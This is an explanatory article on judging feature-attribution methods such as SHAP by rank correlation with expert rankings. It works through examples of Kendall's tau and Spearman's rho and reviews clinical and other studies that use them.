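# Comparing model attributions with expert rankings by rank correlation, and the limits of the comparison

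## What is compared when a model's ranking is set against an expert's

A feature attribution method explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each input, or *feature*, a number for how much it contributed to that output. In a medical model, the features might include a patient's age and pulse rate. Researchers often want to check that these numbers, called *attributions*, make sense to people who know the field. One common check is to rank the features by attribution, ask experts to rank the same features by importance, and report how well the two rankings match. The match is often measured with a rank correlation coefficient, such as Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) to 1 (the two are the same).

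*Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes models trained in Taiwan on the records of 8,464 admissions of children to predict which children would go to intensive care, or die, within 24 hours. The best model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The team computed its attributions with SHAP, a method described below, and sorted the features by attribution. Three paediatricians then rated the importance of the features on a five-point scale, and the team sorted the features again by average rating.

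The model's list began with lowest pulse rate, peak body temperature, age, lowest diastolic blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. The doctors' list began with immunodeficiency, lowest oxygen saturation, solid tumours, respiratory disease and cardiovascular disease. Three features appeared in both top tens. Liu and colleagues took this as support for the model, but three is not many. The model had up to 41 features, and if both lists covered all 41, two random orders would share 2.4 of their top ten features on average.

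A rank correlation compares the full order of both lists, whereas an overlap count ignores most of the order and a verbal judgment is even less precise. For example, *Temporal Fusion Nexus* (Kumar, Rauch and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts outcomes after a kidney transplant and reports that the model's SHAP attributions align closely with experts' clinical reasoning. A rank correlation would turn a claim like this into a single number, but what that number measures depends on how each ranking was produced.

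### From a prediction to attributions

SHAP builds on the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who cooperate. In the version for models, the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, give the formula in essentially this form:

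$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Here φ_j is the attribution of feature j, F is the set of all features, and M is the number of features. The set S is any group of features that excludes j, and |S| is its size. The term v(S) is the model's expected output given only this patient's values for the features in S, so the bracket is the change in expected output when j is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before j. The formula therefore averages the effect of learning j's value over all orderings.

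A small invented example makes the arithmetic visible. A ward model uses pulse, temperature and age, and its average predicted risk is 30%. For one patient the expected output is 40% given the pulse alone, 34% given the temperature alone and 32% given the age alone. It is 50% given pulse and temperature, 44% given pulse and age, 36% given temperature and age, and 60% given all three. With three features the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the attribution of pulse is

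(1/3)(60 − 36) + (1/6)(50 − 34) + (1/6)(44 − 32) + (1/3)(40 − 30) = 16 percentage points.

The same calculation gives 9 points for temperature and 5 for age. The three attributions add up to 30 points, the gap between this patient's risk and the average risk. Exact Shapley attributions always add up to this gap.

The exact sum needs v(S) for 2^M groups, about 2.2 trillion for 41 features, so SHAP software approximates the sum or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model. The software also needs a rule for replacing the features treated as unknown. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight variants of the Shapley value that differ only in this rule.

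LIME, another popular method, fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs on cases close to the one in question and uses the simple model's terms as attributions. Aas and colleagues illustrate how LIME differs from Shapley values with a driver's predicted risk of crashing his car. Shapley values explain why his predicted risk differs from that of the average licence holder, and LIME values explain why it differs from that of similar drivers. Permutation importance is calculated over a whole dataset by shuffling one feature's values across the patients and recording how much the model's accuracy falls.

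### From attributions to a model ordering

The 16, 9 and 5 points above are local attributions, because they concern one patient. A global attribution summarises many patients, usually as the mean of the absolute values of a feature's local attributions across patients. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023) uses this method for models that predict deterioration on hospital wards and readmission after discharge. Sorting the features by this mean, largest first, gives the *model ordering*.

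Each of these steps is a choice. The table adds two more invented patients to the example and averages the attributions in two ways.

| Feature | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Mean of absolute values | Mean with signs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | +16 | −8 | −6 | 10 | +0.7 |
| Temperature | +9 | +3 | +3 | 5 | +5 |
| Age | +5 | −11 | +2 | 6 | −1.3 |

Ranking the features by their mean absolute attribution gives pulse, age, temperature. Averaging the signed attributions and then sorting by size reverses that order. A doctor who ranked the features pulse, age, temperature would therefore have a rank correlation of 1 with the first list and −1 with the second, although the model, the attribution method and the patients are the same.

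Some researchers average attributions with their signs kept. *A novel use of AI for prediction of clinical deterioration* reports signed means for a model in a post-acute hospital, including +2.18 for pulse rate, +1.64 for respiratory rate, −0.39 for body mass index and +0.10 for age. A clinician can use the signs to see whether a feature tends to raise or lower the predicted risk. But +0.10 for age could mean that age has little effect on the predictions, or that it raises the risk considerably for some patients and lowers it considerably for others.

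The model's ranking also depends on which patients are included. In *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System*, a model with seven inputs predicts deterioration. Temperature ranks first across all observations, but systolic blood pressure, level of consciousness and heart rate contribute most in the observations with the highest predicted risk. A doctor who rates the importance of features for "deterioration" may well be picturing a high-risk patient. *Before the Clinic* (2025) reports that clinicians expect to see feature importance for both the individual and the population, so a comparison has to specify which the experts were asked to rank.

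Averaging also pushes rare conditions down the list. Aas and colleagues show that, for a linear model with independent features, the Shapley attribution reduces to β_j(x_j − E[x_j]), the feature's coefficient times the difference between this patient's value and the average. If a share p of patients have a yes-or-no feature, its attribution has size |β|(1 − p) for those who have it and |β|p for those who don't, so its mean absolute value is 2|β|p(1 − p). A condition present in 2% of patients then gets about a thirteenth of the global attribution of one present in half of them, even if both raise an affected patient's risk by the same amount. The formula does not apply exactly to the Taiwanese model, because a random forest is not linear. But a similar effect could have contributed to immunodeficiency's low rank there, if few of the children had the condition.

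Finally, sorting discards the distances between the scores. In the table, scores of 10, 6 and 5 become first, second and third, which hides the near-tie between age and temperature. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) replaces each attribution with a range. For one patient in its diabetes example, the ranges for plasma glucose and body mass index overlap, so their order is ambiguous, though both rank clearly above all other features. An ordinary ranking would still put one of the two first.

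### What the experts put in order

The *expert ordering* is the list of features sorted by the importance that domain experts give them, individually or pooled. Experts usually rate each feature, and the features are then sorted by average rating. The wording of the question put to the experts matters as much as the arithmetic. *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* describes a careful version in which five physicians, who knew neither the purpose of the exercise nor the model's ranking, scored 30 features from 1 to 5 for clinical relevance. Twelve of the features came from one patient's list and 18 from the list for the whole population, so even here the physicians scored a mixture of local and global features.

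An expert's ranking by "clinical relevance" concerns patients, whereas a model's ranking concerns that model's output, so the two can differ for good reasons. Liu and colleagues trained their model to predict an outcome that was largely a decision by doctors, namely whether to send the child to intensive care. They suggest that doctors manage children with weak immune systems so proactively that fewer of them need early intensive care, which would give immunodeficiency little weight in the model. If this explanation is correct, the attributions described the model accurately even though the paediatricians were right that immunodeficiency is dangerous.

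### Plausibility and faithfulness

The *plausibility* of an explanation is how far it matches what people expect or would say themselves, while its *faithfulness* is how far it reflects what the model computes. Comparing a model's ranking with an expert's measures plausibility directly, because the expert's expectations are the standard. Some studies explicitly name plausibility as the criterion. In *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors*, three specialists judged whether each of the model's top ten factors was clinically plausible for the patient, and a factor passed if two of the three agreed.

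Testing faithfulness does not require an expert. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) uses a deletion test on six models that predict how goods travel. Removing the five features with the highest SHAP attributions moved the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average and flipped 22.5% of the predictions. Removing five random features moved them by 4.7 points and flipped 5.2%. This is good evidence that the top SHAP features included ones the models depended on, but it does not show whether a freight expert would have picked the same features.

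Hospital data offer clear cases where the features that help a model predict an outcome differ from those an expert would name as its causes. Brankovic and colleagues looked at patients whose deterioration their models had correctly predicted. For XGBoost models, which are also built from decision trees, an administrative feature such as length of stay had the largest SHAP attribution in 37% of these cases. *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (2023) likewise reports that the number of recorded vital signs ranked near the top of a deterioration model's list, next to the oxygen and blood-pressure readings that clinicians recognise. Staff probably take more readings from patients they are already worried about, so the count can predict deterioration even though a doctor would not name it as a cause. An attribution method that ranks the count highly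 may be perfectly faithful to the model, but its ranking will agree less with an expert's as a result.

Some evaluations do not separate faithfulness from agreement with experts. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) defines a single score, Feature Importance Clarity, for both how well a model identifies the features behind a prediction and whether clinical experts would expect those features. A low value could then come from a failure of either kind. Dingle (2023), in *A Comparison and Analysis of Explainable Clinical Decision Making*, keeps the two separate. In one study, a panel of clinicians reviews the feature importances of models for intensive-care patients. In another, he retrains models on only the most important features, or only the rest, and compares their performance. Retraining is closer to a test of faithfulness but not quite one,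 because a retrained model can do well on features that the original model barely used if they carry the same information.

### Three things the number could be about

Researchers have used agreement with people to judge different things. Aas and colleagues cite an experiment by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP, in which human explanations agreed much more strongly with Shapley values than with LIME, and this counts in favour of Shapley values as an attribution method. Liu and colleagues treat the agreement they found as further validation of their model. They also propose that the model could help train less experienced physicians, where a mismatch would count against the physician.

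A rank correlation cannot by itself show why a model's ranking differs from the experts'. Suppose the experts rank oxygen saturation first and the attributions rank it tenth. This disagreement lowers the coefficient by the same amount whatever its cause. The attribution method may have misdescribed a model that depends heavily on oxygen saturation. The attributions may instead be accurate, and the model may give too little weight to a variable that matters. Or the experts may overrate oxygen saturation for this group of patients, perhaps because they were thinking of the sickest ones.

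A high coefficient is no easier to interpret, because the model's errors and the attribution method's errors can cancel. A ward model's output might depend mostly on how often nurses take readings. One attribution method correctly ranks the number of readings first. Another divides the credit for it among oxygen saturation, pulse and blood pressure, which tend to vary with it. Clinicians would rank the features much as the second method does, so a team that chose between the methods by rank correlation would pick the one that misrepresents what the model relies on.

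## How Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho score two orderings

Kendall's tau depends on how many pairs of features two rankings put in the same order. Spearman's rho depends on how much each feature's rank differs between the two. The formulas below assume that neither ranking contains ties, meaning features that share a rank.

A pair of features is *concordant* if both lists put the two features in the same order and *discordant* if the lists put them in opposite orders. A list of n features contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If C of them are concordant and D are discordant, then

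$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

For rho, let d be the difference between a feature's ranks in the two lists. Then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The statistician Maurice Kendall proposed tau for two rankings of the same objects in *A new measure of rank correlation* (1938) and described it as easy to calculate. Rho is named after the psychologist Charles Spearman and is usually traced to his *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904). The formula with squared differences may be slightly later. The reading list of an old textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, credits a 1906 paper by Spearman with suggesting a rank method and Karl Pearson with an improved formula in 1907.

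### A worked example

Suppose a group of experts ranks six features by importance for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model's mean absolute attributions give a second ranking. All the numbers are invented.

| Feature | Expert rank | Mean absolute attribution | Model rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Blood pressure | 2 | 0.34 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
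| Breathing rate | 3 | 0.18 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 4 | 0.09 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Temperature | 5 | 0.02 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| White cell count | 6 | 0.11 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Six features make 15 pairs, and three of these are discordant:

- lactate and blood pressure
- age and white cell count
- temperature and white cell count

The other 12 are concordant, so tau is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. The number of discordant pairs is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one list into the other. Here, one swap exchanges lactate and blood pressure, and two more move white cell count up past temperature and age.

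The squared differences add up to 8, so rho is 1 − (6 × 8)/(6 × 35) = 0.77. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation formula gives the same number when applied to the ranks. Each set of ranks has a mean of 3.5 and a sum of squared deviations of 17.5, and the products of the paired deviations add up to 13.5, so the correlation is 13.5/17.5 = 0.77.

### Reading tau as a share of pairs

Tau has a simple reading in terms of pairs. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* defines it through the number of concordant pairs alone, since without ties every other pair is discordant. Rearranging that definition gives

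$$\frac{C}{n(n-1)/2}=\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

In the sepsis example, tau is 0.60 and 12 of the 15 pairs, or 80%, are in the same order, which matches (1 + 0.60)/2 = 0.80. A tau of 0 means that half the pairs agree, as they would on average for two unrelated orderings, and a tau of 0.8 means that 90% agree.

A tau of 0.8 means that two rankings agree on 90% of pairs. Five models, for instance, make ten pairs, and tau is 0.8 when nine are concordant and one is discordant. With eight concordant pairs, tau would be 0.6. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) gets this conversion wrong. The paper studies metrics for judging how well a model estimates its own uncertainty. It ranks a set of models by each metric, ranks them again by how useful they are for decisions, and computes tau between the two rankings. It then states that a tau of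 0.8 means that "80% of all pairwise model comparisons" agree.

The slip is only in the explanation and doesn't affect the taus that Schneider and colleagues report. But a reader who followed it and took tau as the percentage of agreeing pairs would underestimate the agreement, and the error grows as tau falls. In a case study of a wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead, two of their proposed metrics have a median tau of 0.16 with the farm's payoff. If there are no ties, that means agreement on about 58% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. A standard metric, the negative log-likelihood, has a median tau of −0.16, which can't be a percentage of pairs and corresponds to agreement on about 42% of them.

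Some researchers use the name tau for the share of concordant pairs itself. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) compares a language model's ordering of possible answers with the ordering by human votes, and defines a "gated Kendall's τ" as this share. It runs from 0 to 1, and would be 0.80 for the sepsis example and about 0.5 for two unrelated orderings without ties. A reader who mistook that 0.5 for an ordinary tau would see fair agreement where there is none. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, avoids the problem by reporting tau, rho and "pairwise accuracy" separately. Its tau corrects for ties, but equals ordinary tau when there are none. The three measures would be 0.60, 0.77 and 80% for the sepsis lists.

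### Why tau and rho differ

Both coefficients have the form 1 − 2 × (disorder/largest possible disorder). For tau, the disorder is the number of discordant pairs, which is 3 out of a possible 15 in the example. For rho, it is the sum of squared rank differences, which is 8 out of a possible 70.

The sum of squared differences can also be written in terms of discordant pairs, and this shows exactly how the two coefficients differ. Number the features by expert rank, and let r_i be the model's rank for feature i. Expanding the squares gives

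$$\sum d^2=2\sum i^2-2\sum i\,r_i$$

The rank r_i is the number of features that the model places at or above feature i. So the sum of i·r_i contains, besides one term for each feature on its own, one term for each pair: the expert rank of whichever feature the model places lower. For two features i and j, with i ranked higher by the experts, that term is j if the pair is concordant and i if it is discordant. Each discordant pair therefore reduces the sum by j − i, the gap between the two features in the experts' list. If all pairs were concordant, the sum would equal the sum of i². It follows that

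$$\sum d^2=2\sum_{\text{discordant pairs}}(j-i)$$

In the sepsis example, the three gaps are 1, 2 and 1, and twice their sum is 8, as in the table. So each discordant pair lowers tau by the same amount but lowers rho in proportion to its gap. A feature that the model moves a long way creates discordant pairs with wide gaps, so rho falls more steeply.

The next table compares the sepsis example with four other model orderings. It lists the ranks in the experts' order, from lactate to white cell count.

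| Change from the experts' order | Model ranks | Discordant pairs | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sepsis example | 2, 1, 3, 5, 6, 4 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Three separate swaps of neighbours | 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Lactate falls from first to fourth | 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Top two swapped, next three reversed | 2, 1, 5, 4, 3, 6 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Lactate falls from first to last | 6, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

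The first three orderings have the same tau, but their rho ranges from 0.66 to 0.83. The third and fourth are more troubling, because which one is closer to the experts' ranking depends on the coefficient. Tau is higher for the ordering in which lactate falls to fourth, while rho is higher for the one with four short reversals. A team comparing two attribution methods could therefore change which one scores higher by switching coefficients.

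This can't happen with very short lists. With three items and no ties, tau can only be 1, 1/3, −1/3 or −1, and the matching values of rho are 1, 1/2, −1/2 and −1. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026) uses tau to compare rankings of three air-pollution forecasting models, and says rho should lead to the same qualitative conclusions. It chooses tau on the grounds that each discordant pair is a reversal in the order of two models, while rho treats ranks as if they were scores.

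That argument also applies to features. A one-place difference in a model ordering has no fixed size. In the sepsis example, first and second place are 0.04 apart, and second and third are 0.12 apart. Rho treats these steps as equal when it weights a discordant pair by its gap. However, clinicians may well worry more about a model that drops lactate from first to last than about one that shuffles several neighbours, and rho is more sensitive than tau to such a large move. Researchers can defend either coefficient if they choose it before they see the results. Neither gives extra weight to the top of the list, so swapping lactate and blood pressure lowers either one by the same amount as swapping temperature and white cell count.

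When agreement is positive, rho is usually larger than tau because most disagreements are between features that are close together in the list. The average gap over all pairs is (n + 1)/3, or 2.33 for six features, and rho exceeds tau whenever the average gap over discordant pairs is smaller. In the last row of the table, the discordant pairs have an average gap of 3, so rho is smaller than tau. The difference can be large in long lists too. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.8, tau is about 0.59 and rho about 0.79.

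A rho of 0.77 in one paper does not necessarily indicate better agreement than a tau of 0.60 in another, because both values can come from the same pair of lists. Even two values of tau may not be comparable, because their meaning depends on how ties are treated and how many features are ranked.

### Verbal labels

Researchers often translate a coefficient into a word such as "moderate" or "strong". Spearman would probably have disliked this, because he wanted "a plain numerical symbol" for a correspondence rather than "large", "medium" or "small".

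The sepsis example shows one reason for his caution. In a 2018 table, Schober and others label correlations from 0.40 to 0.69 moderate and those from 0.70 to 0.89 strong. By this table, the agreement between the experts and the model is moderate if the researchers report tau and strong if they report rho. Neither coefficient would count as strong on the scale that Granato proposed in 2014 for stormwater studies, where the label starts at 0.85. Schober and others warn that such cutoffs are arbitrary. For tau, the share of pairs in the same order is more informative than any of these labels, because "moderate" would cover shares from 70% to about 85%.

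Labels can also come from a different statistic. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, derive an exact formula for Shapley values in naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. They compare the order of features it gives with the order from an older measure, the weight of evidence. They compute tau with standard software for each case in ten datasets, then average over the cases. The averages range from 0.82 to 1.00.

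Their description of the coefficient fits Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several raters and ranges from 0 to 1, rather than tau, which can be negative. They write that the coefficient can range from 0 to 1, that values of 0.9 or more are usually considered very good, and that a high value means that "the appraisers apply essentially the same standard". This comparison has no appraisers, because both orderings come from formulas. The confusion matters because the scales differ. For two lists without ties, W equals (1 + rho)/2, so the sepsis example would have a W of 0.89, just short of "very good", but a tau of only 0.60.

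Lemaire and colleagues describe their results as ranging from fair to near-perfect agreement, citing a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. That paper's labels are for kappa, which measures how often two raters put cases into the same category, beyond what chance would produce. On its scale, "fair" means 0.21 to 0.40 and "almost perfect" means anything above 0.80, so the label "fair" doesn't match the scale it came from. This doesn't undermine the finding, because a tau of 0.82 means that about 91% of pairs are in the same order if there are no ties, which is close agreement.

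A better way to judge the size of a tau is to compute it for a simple alternative as well. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate the quality of primary-school mathematics lessons from transcripts. They used tau to compare the models' ratings with those of trained human raters and with how much the teachers' pupils learned. For reference, they also computed tau for simpler predictors, such as the teacher's years of experience. The same approach would work for attributions. If sorting the six sepsis features by their simple correlation with the outcome also gave a tau of 0.60 with the experts, the model's ordering would agree with them no better than one that needs no model.

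### What the ranks leave out

Both coefficients use only the order of the attributions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Kendall tau metric* states that tau is invariant under strictly increasing transformations. Researchers can therefore square every mean absolute attribution, take its logarithm, or make any other change that keeps the features in the same order, and tau will not change.

Suppose the hospital retrains the sepsis model and the attributions change as follows.

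| Feature | Attribution before | Attribution after | Model rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0.34 | 0.990 | 1 |
| Lactate | 0.30 | 0.030 | 2 |
| Breathing rate | 0.18 | 0.010 | 3 |
| White cell count | 0.11 | 0.006 | 4 |
| Age | 0.09 | 0.003 | 5 |
| Temperature | 0.02 | 0.001 | 6 |

The total is 1.04 in both columns, but blood pressure's share of it rises from 33% to 95%. If the attributions are accurate, the new model relies almost entirely on blood pressure. Tau with the experts is still 0.60 and rho is still 0.77. Between the two columns, tau and rho are both 1, while the ordinary correlation of the attributions is 0.67. An expert who ranked lactate first and blood pressure second, and who thought both mattered a great deal, would surely object more to the second model than to the first, but a rank correlation gives both models the same score.

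A change of 0.03 in one attribution can affect tau more than a change of 0.65 in another. In the original model, age has an attribution of 0.09 and white cell count has 0.11. If age's attribution rose to 0.12, age would move up to fourth place. Only two discordant pairs would remain, and tau would rise from 0.60 to 0.73.

Lemaire and colleagues computed exact Shapley values and correlated their mean absolute values with those from KernelSHAP, a general-purpose approximation. On Twonorm, a dataset with 20 features, the ordinary correlation was 0.90 and tau was 0.71. Without ties, this tau corresponds to 28 discordant pairs out of 190. They attribute the low tau to many features having nearly equal Shapley values, so that small numerical differences change their ranks. The two calculations also explained different quantities, one the log odds of a class and the other its probability. But close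 values are a plausible reason for the gap between the two coefficients, and someone who saw only the tau might have concluded that the methods disagreed about which features matter.

Discarding magnitudes still makes sense because experts' ratings and a model's attributions are in different units. A doctor's 4 out of 5 has no equivalent in percentage points of predicted risk. Raters also use scales differently, and some give high marks to nearly everything. Hardy and Kim chose tau partly to avoid comparing absolute scores, which are vulnerable to noise and to each rater's habits. When both sides provide meaningful magnitudes, researchers can also report an ordinary correlation, as Schneider and colleagues do for their metrics. When the experts provide only an order, researchers can print the attributions beside the ranks so that readers can see whether a discordant pair reflects a large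 or negligible difference.

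## How expert orderings are obtained, and what comparisons have found

Clinicians rarely have a finished ranking ready, like the one in the sepsis example, so researchers usually ask them to rank all the features, rate each one, sort them into a few tiers of importance, or compare them in pairs. Some researchers instead derive the order from a written guideline. The same clinicians can give different orderings under different methods, which changes the rank correlation with the model.

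### Full rankings and pairwise choices

The most direct method is to ask each expert to rank all the features. This works for short lists, but the Taiwanese pneumonia model had up to 41 features. Sorting 41 items can take 165 or more comparisons, because there are 41! possible orders and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain. An expert with limited time will probably think hard about the top and bottom of the list and fill in the middle more or less arbitrarily, but tau gives every place the same weight.

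Pairwise choices make each question easier, because a doctor only has to say whether, for example, pulse rate or oxygen saturation matters more. But 41 features make 820 pairs, so researchers would normally show each expert a sample of the pairs and fit a statistical model to the answers. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, gives each feature i a strength s_i and sets the probability that an expert picks feature i over feature j at s_i/(s_i + s_j). Sorting the features by strength gives the expert ordering.

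The Bradley–Terry model assumes that importance lies on a single scale, and a panel's choices may not fit one. Suppose one doctor ranks lactate first, then blood pressure, then age; a second ranks blood pressure, age, lactate; and a third ranks age, lactate, blood pressure. Two of the three rank lactate above blood pressure, two rank blood pressure above age, and two rank age above lactate, so no ordering agrees with all three majorities. The model would give the three features equal strengths, although every doctor had a definite order.

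### Ratings sorted by their average

Rating takes less work because it needs only one judgment per feature. Liu and colleagues had three paediatricians, with 5, 10 and more than 20 years of experience, rate features. Three ratings on a five-point scale have only 13 possible averages, so a list of 41 features must contain ties.

Averages also depend on how widely each doctor spreads the ratings. Suppose one doctor rates oxygen saturation 5 and fever 1, while two others rate oxygen saturation 3 and fever 4. Oxygen saturation has the higher average, 3.7 to 3.0, even though two of the three doctors consider fever more important. Converting each doctor's ratings to ranks before averaging would remove this effect, but would also ignore how strongly the first doctor felt.

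Paediatricians had also selected the candidate features for the Taiwanese study. The comparison could therefore show disagreement about how to rank variables that doctors already considered relevant, but not about variables they had left out.

In *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes*, four internists and a cardiologist rated the inputs of CLOUT, a neural network that predicts death from the records of 7,537 intensive-care patients. The researchers calculated a feature's attribution by setting it to zero and recording how far the predicted probability of death fell.

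For the 12 patient-level features, the researchers drew four at random from the model's top 20, four from places 20 to 50 and four from the rest. This is a sensible way to cover a long list with few questions, but it probably makes agreement easier, since the doctors' ranking is more likely to match the model's on features far apart in the list than on neighbours.

The researchers used Pearson correlations between the scores, not rank correlations. For the 12 features, CLOUT's attributions had an average correlation of 0.58 with the individual physicians' scores, compared with 0.52 for the weights of a logistic regression, a much simpler model. The correlations with the physicians' average scores were 0.64 for CLOUT and 0.61 for the logistic regression.

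The abstract describes CLOUT's advantage as statistically significant, but the tests don't support this. They compare each model's agreement with the physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another. Logistic regression fell significantly short of the physicians' agreement and CLOUT did not, which doesn't show that the two models differ. With only 12 features, a standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.64 runs from about 0.10 to 0.89, so a gap of 0.03 is very weak evidence of a difference.

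For the population-level features, the average correlations with the physicians were −0.19 for diagnosis codes, −0.43 for medications and −0.37 for laboratory results. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of many serious conditions, which averaging pushes down the model's list. Each correlation is also based on only a few of the 18 features. Still, the patient-level result alone would suggest much better agreement than the population-level result alone.

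### Tiers and points

Experts may be able to say that a feature is important but not whether it is fourth or fifth. In *Matching the expert’s knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*, Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi therefore had production experts and data analysts jointly label each feature as low, medium or high in importance. The data came from a company that builds machines for making tissue paper, and the labels covered 15 features for predicting the paper's bulk and 17 for predicting its resistance.

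For bulk, the panel put three features in the high tier, six in the medium tier and six in the low tier. The researchers split the model ordering the same way, with its first three features as high, the next six as medium and the rest as low, and counted how many features landed in the tier the panel had given them. They did this for SHAP and for their own method, BoCSoR, which counts how often changing one feature alone changes the model's answer in cases where the model is close to switching. BoCSoR matched the panel better in most of the comparisons.

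A random ordering would put 36% of the features in the right tier for bulk and 38% for resistance, so any accuracy should be compared with those figures. The measure is also crude. Swapping the features in third and fourth place can produce two errors, while swapping those in fourth and ninth place changes nothing. Moving a feature from high to low counts as one error, as does moving it from high to medium.

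Scoring features with points keeps more information than sorting them into tiers. In *Consistency of XAI Models against Medical Expertise*, Arnaud, Elbattah and colleagues (2024) propose that physicians distribute 100 points among the features behind a prediction. The model predicts whether an emergency patient at a French hospital will need admission. The researchers would rescale the sizes of the SHAP attributions to total 100 as well, then compare the two sets of scores with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference is zero. If the test found no significant difference, they would conclude that the two explanations are essentially the same.

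Testing whether the average difference between two sets of points is zero can't show whether they agree if both sets cover the same features and add up to 100, because the average difference is then always zero. Suppose a physician gives age 70 points, heart rate 20 and temperature 10, and SHAP gives them 10, 20 and 70. The differences are 60, 0 and −60, which average zero, so the test would indicate perfect consistency even though Kendall's tau is −1. Keeping the signs of the contributions would not fix the problem, because the test would then compare only the net totals.

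The protocol of Arnaud and colleagues includes a separate test for each feature, which could detect such a reversal, but only if the overall test first finds a difference. Their paper describes a plan for at least 11 physicians with at least 20 cases each, and reports no results. Under the plan, physicians can give points only to features that the model has flagged, not to any it has missed. Using points is a good idea, and a rank correlation for each case would avoid the arithmetic problem.

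### Guidelines, lists and hospital records

Reading an order off a guideline takes almost no effort, but guidelines often contain no order. Liu and colleagues cite American guidelines that recommend intensive care for children with pneumonia who need ventilation, have low blood pressure or have low oxygen saturation. This recommendation identifies three important signs but doesn't rank them or anything else. Early-warning scores, which give points for abnormal vital signs, provide more of an order, as do explicit decision rules such as those cardiologists use to read electrocardiograms.

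Guidelines can also influence the data. If doctors send children with low oxygen to intensive care because a guideline recommends it, a model that predicts those decisions will learn to use oxygen saturation. Comparing its attributions with the same guideline partly measures how closely the doctors followed it.

Brankovic and colleagues used a list of predictors of hospital readmission that senior health administrators had suggested. It included earlier inpatient stays, earlier emergency visits, age, a socioeconomic index and whether the stay lasted more than a day. The list is unranked, so the only simple comparison is to count how many of its items appear among the model's top features.

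*Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* reports such a count for a children's hospital. The top five features of a logistic regression included one of the experts' predictors. The top fives from SHAP and from Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD), a method for neural networks, each included at least three. But the count depends on what qualifies as a match. SHAP's top five contained earlier inpatient stays, a clear match, and length of stay, which is close to the experts' "longer than a day". The other three were the number of different pathology tests, an elective status of "not assigned" and "planned the same day", and none is an obvious third match.

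Brankovic and colleagues also compared attributions with a record that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. One hospital's alarm system recorded which vital sign had set off each alert. For every alert that a model had correctly predicted, they checked whether the feature with the largest attribution came from that vital sign. It did in 48% of cases for XGBoost with SHAP, 69% for a neural network with SHAP, and 73% for the neural network with DTD.

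The low figure for XGBoost is mostly due to length of stay, which often ranked first but can't set off an alarm. When the researchers excluded cases with an administrative feature in first place, the match rose to between 75% and 80% for all three combinations. They call the recorded triggers "true causes", which is too strong, because a trigger is the first measurement to cross a threshold and the underlying illness may have affected several others. The comparison also uses only the top feature. The researchers computed Spearman's rho for whole orderings only between attribution methods and between repeated runs. They assessed the match with clinical knowledge qualitatively, and discussed its clinical implications with one specialist.

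### Images

Radiologists can't practically rank tens of thousands of pixels by hand, so they mark regions or grade the model's explanation instead. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*, Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan explained the outputs of a neural network that labels tumours in mammograms (breast X-rays) as benign or malignant. They used LIME, SHAP and RISE, which masks random parts of an image and records how the output changes. They calculated Kendall's tau only between these three methods.

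Two radiologists graded 30 explanations, produced by three methods for ten mammograms, from 0 (complete disagreement with their own opinion) to 3 (complete agreement). Neither radiologist gave any explanation a 3, and the average grade was 0.6. They said the explanations highlighted fragments of the tumour along with many irrelevant areas. This is fairly strong evidence that the explanations didn't match what radiologists look for, although ten images are too few to rank the three methods.

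Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle, in *Is our attention misplaced?*, report much higher agreement on chest X-rays and mammograms. They compared the areas that most influenced two kinds of neural network with areas that radiologists had marked. They turned each map into a yes or no for every pixel, and the two maps agreed on between 88% and 97% of pixels.

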